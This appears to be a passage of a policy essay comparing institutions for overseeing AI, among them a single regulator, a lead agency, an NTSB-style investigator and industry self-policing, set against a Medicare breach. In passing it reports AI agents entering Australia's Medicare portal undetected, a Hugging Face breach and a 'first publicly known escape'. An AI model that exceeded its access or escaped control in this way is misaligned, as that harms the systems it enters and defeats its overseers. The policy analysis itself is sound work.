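
1. technical and operational controls, including monitoring that keeps models from hacking systems unintentionally
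2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and CNA reports that the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting by the same date.

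The second and third layers address a failure at OpenAI, which had left its hacking tests out of its monitoring. A competent auditor might have asked why. But the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will set standards in meetings among themselves. The administration has not said how it will check their progress. Amazon, which develops its own models, was not among the six companies at the December meeting.

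A company can abandon a promise more easily than it can ignore a state law, because a state attorney general can enforce the law against it. California and Illinois have both legislated on independent audits of AI developers. The industry objects to the number of different laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that one federal statute should replace it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says small firms suffer most because they may have to withdraw from states where compliance costs too much.

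Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, replied at the same event that states acted because Congress hadn't. He objected to a federal proposal that would stop states from legislating for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The first publicly known escape came only in July 2026, which supports his point about timing. A federal minimum that allows stricter state laws would address much of his objection, but it would keep some of the variety in state laws that Schruers dislikes.

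The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, shows how unsettled the question of who should lead is. Its original version would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without her Republican co-author, so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict.

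### Europe and Britain

The European Commission comes closest to having the legal power to lead. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. Unlike CAISI, it doesn't depend on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

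The Commission is still not the only AI regulator, because national authorities supervise most uses of AI. If a German bank's agent misbehaved, the bank's financial supervisor could be responsible for the agent and the Commission for the model inside it. What the Commission learns also depends on what developers think they must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the Commission's AI Office about the Australian Medicare breach, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

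Britain has a better-funded testing body but less power over developers. Its AI Security Institute can examine models that companies choose to share, but it has no general regulatory powers, so it can't demand a model or stop a release. Existing regulators fill part of this gap. The Information Commissioner, for example, can act if an agent exposes personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority can act if a bank loses control of an agent. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

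### A single regulator or a lead agency

The case for a single regulator is that it would combine the experts, the records and the legal power. People would know where to complain if an agent destroyed their data, and developers couldn't play one agency off against another. The regulator could also notice when the same flaw appeared in banks, hospitals and car-rental firms.

The most detailed American version is the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal modelled on national bank licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a new authority would license companies worth less than $1 billion, and larger ones would need approval from Congress. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury,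 and company fees would fund the authority.

Requiring Congress to approve the largest companies would give the most powerful developers the strongest reason to lobby. Fee funding protects the authority from hostile budget cuts but also gives it a reason not to refuse or revoke a licence. A more basic problem is that agents work across many sectors. A regulator that judged how a hospital's agent handles prescriptions would need medical staff, and would often duplicate or contradict the health regulator.

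The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split those jobs because an agency that wants an industry to grow may hesitate to restrain it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the same two aims in its name.

Under the lead-agency model, one body coordinates and the others keep their existing powers. CNAS recommends making the standards centre the government's lead on AI risks. It also recommends updating CISA's response playbooks with help from AI companies and running regular exercises. This arrangement could start quickly, because the agencies already exist and know their own fields. If an agent began emptying bank accounts, the centre could test the AI model behind it while bank regulators dealt with the banks.

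A lead agency needs authority as well as a coordinating role, though. If it can't overrule the other agencies, an urgent decision may wait until they agree. The centre that CNAS had in mind has an acting head, funding for about 40 specialists and no power to make developers hand over a model. OpenAI's policy framework also calls for strengthening the centre, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the framework for presenting its obligations as a list when they have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, Congress can't usefully require evaluations for severe risks until somebody has the staff and methods to carry them out.

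For prevention, which institution leads matters less than whether any institution has the power to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November 2026. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, agencies or licensed outside firms would carry out compulsory tests, states could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm. Representative Greg Casar thinks this is too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Enforcing a ban would also require an institution that could detect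 violations.

### An accident investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but doesn't regulate airlines or punish anyone. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, partly so that it could criticise the transport regulators. It can subpoena evidence. It lets manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the machinery, but it excludes lawyers and insurers from that work. It then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations.

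In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft the next day. The National Transportation Safety Board reported a month later that four bolts appeared to be missing, and reached its final conclusions in June 2025. When a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

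An accident investigator for AI would be well informed and independent. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators could have secured OpenAI's logs, examined the unreleased model and published findings for other developers to use. Companies might also be more candid with a body that can't fine them. GovAI has made a related proposal for compulsory investigations, and CNAS has made one for reviews after incidents.

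The Alaska case also shows the limits of relying on an investigator. The investigator had no power to ground the aircraft, so the regulator did, and the full inquiry took 17 months. In that time, an AI developer might replace a model several times. Preliminary findings would reduce that problem, as they did with the bolts. Staffing would be a harder problem, since an investigator would compete with AI companies for the few people who can work out why a model misbehaved.

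The United States has already tried a similar investigative body for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created in 2022, severely criticized Microsoft's security failures in a 2024 report. But it couldn't compel evidence, some of its members worked for technology companies, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them all while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. An AI investigator would need a statute that protected its members and gave it subpoena power.

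### Letting the companies police themselves

One argument for industry self-policing is that developers have more information than regulators and can act faster. Their engineers could revise a standard in weeks, while a federal regulation usually takes a year or more. The US nuclear industry's inspection body shows that competitors can discipline one another, but it had a strong regulator behind it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

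Senator Hawley opposes letting AI companies help write their own regulations or giving them an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate. "No to them writing the regulations," he said at a hearing on 30 September, as MeriTalk reported. He thinks executives shouldn't be able to claim that their products are out of control while avoiding responsibility for the damage.

Part of his objection is about incentives. Suppose that monitoring every hacking test would cost developers $120 million a year together and save outsiders $300 million. Developers that wrote their own standard and cared only about money would require the monitoring only if they expected to pay more than 40% of outsiders' losses. Hawley's liability bill would raise the share they expect to pay, so it would also make self-written standards less dangerous.

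Suppose six companies agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. The agreement would be hard to judge under antitrust law because it might protect the public or slow smaller rivals. Without an agreement, each company has a reason not to wait long. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own. The difference is consistent with companies accepting a burden more readily when their competitors must bear it too. A public body could remove the need for an antitrust exemption by consulting the companies and then setting the period itself.

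### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice that its agents had entered the Medicare portal, and another month to tell the Australian government. Services Australia is part of a government with its own police, cyber agency and diplomats, far more than PocketOS had. But none of them told Services Australia what had happened, because the evidence was in an American company's records.

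| Model | The 54 days before OpenAI noticed | The month before it told Australia | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single US regulator | Could have required monitoring | Could have required notice and fined delay | Could order changes |
| US lead agency | No effect without power to require monitoring | Could have called its Australian counterpart, if OpenAI had told it | Could coordinate the two governments |
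| Accident investigator | No effect on the first case | No effect unless the law required a report to it | Could publish what happened |
| Self-policing | Depended on OpenAI's monitoring | Depended on OpenAI's choice | OpenAI's own account |

The last row describes what happened. The accord would have changed little, because its external auditors report to a company's board rather than to the people the company's agents harm. A single regulator does best in the middle columns, provided that its rules protect foreign victims. Legislators usually write safety laws for their own residents, so an American regulator might have considered an intrusion in Canberra outside its responsibility.

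Designating a lead agency would have been the easiest way to shorten the month that passed before the affected government was notified. CISA and its Australian counterpart were among the agencies that issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026, so officials in the two countries already knew whom to contact. A law requiring developers to notify CISA, and CISA to notify the affected government, could have cut the delay after discovery to a day or two.

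Aviation has a useful rule for harm that crosses borders. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the plane may send representatives with technical advisers. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led and the American NTSB took part. Under a similar agreement for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, and an American investigator would have obtained OpenAI's logs for it, though too late to help Services Australia. The United States might refuse to show another government how an advanced model works. The American investigator could still share the record of what the agents did inside the portal, because that record concerns Australia's own system and reveals much less about the model.
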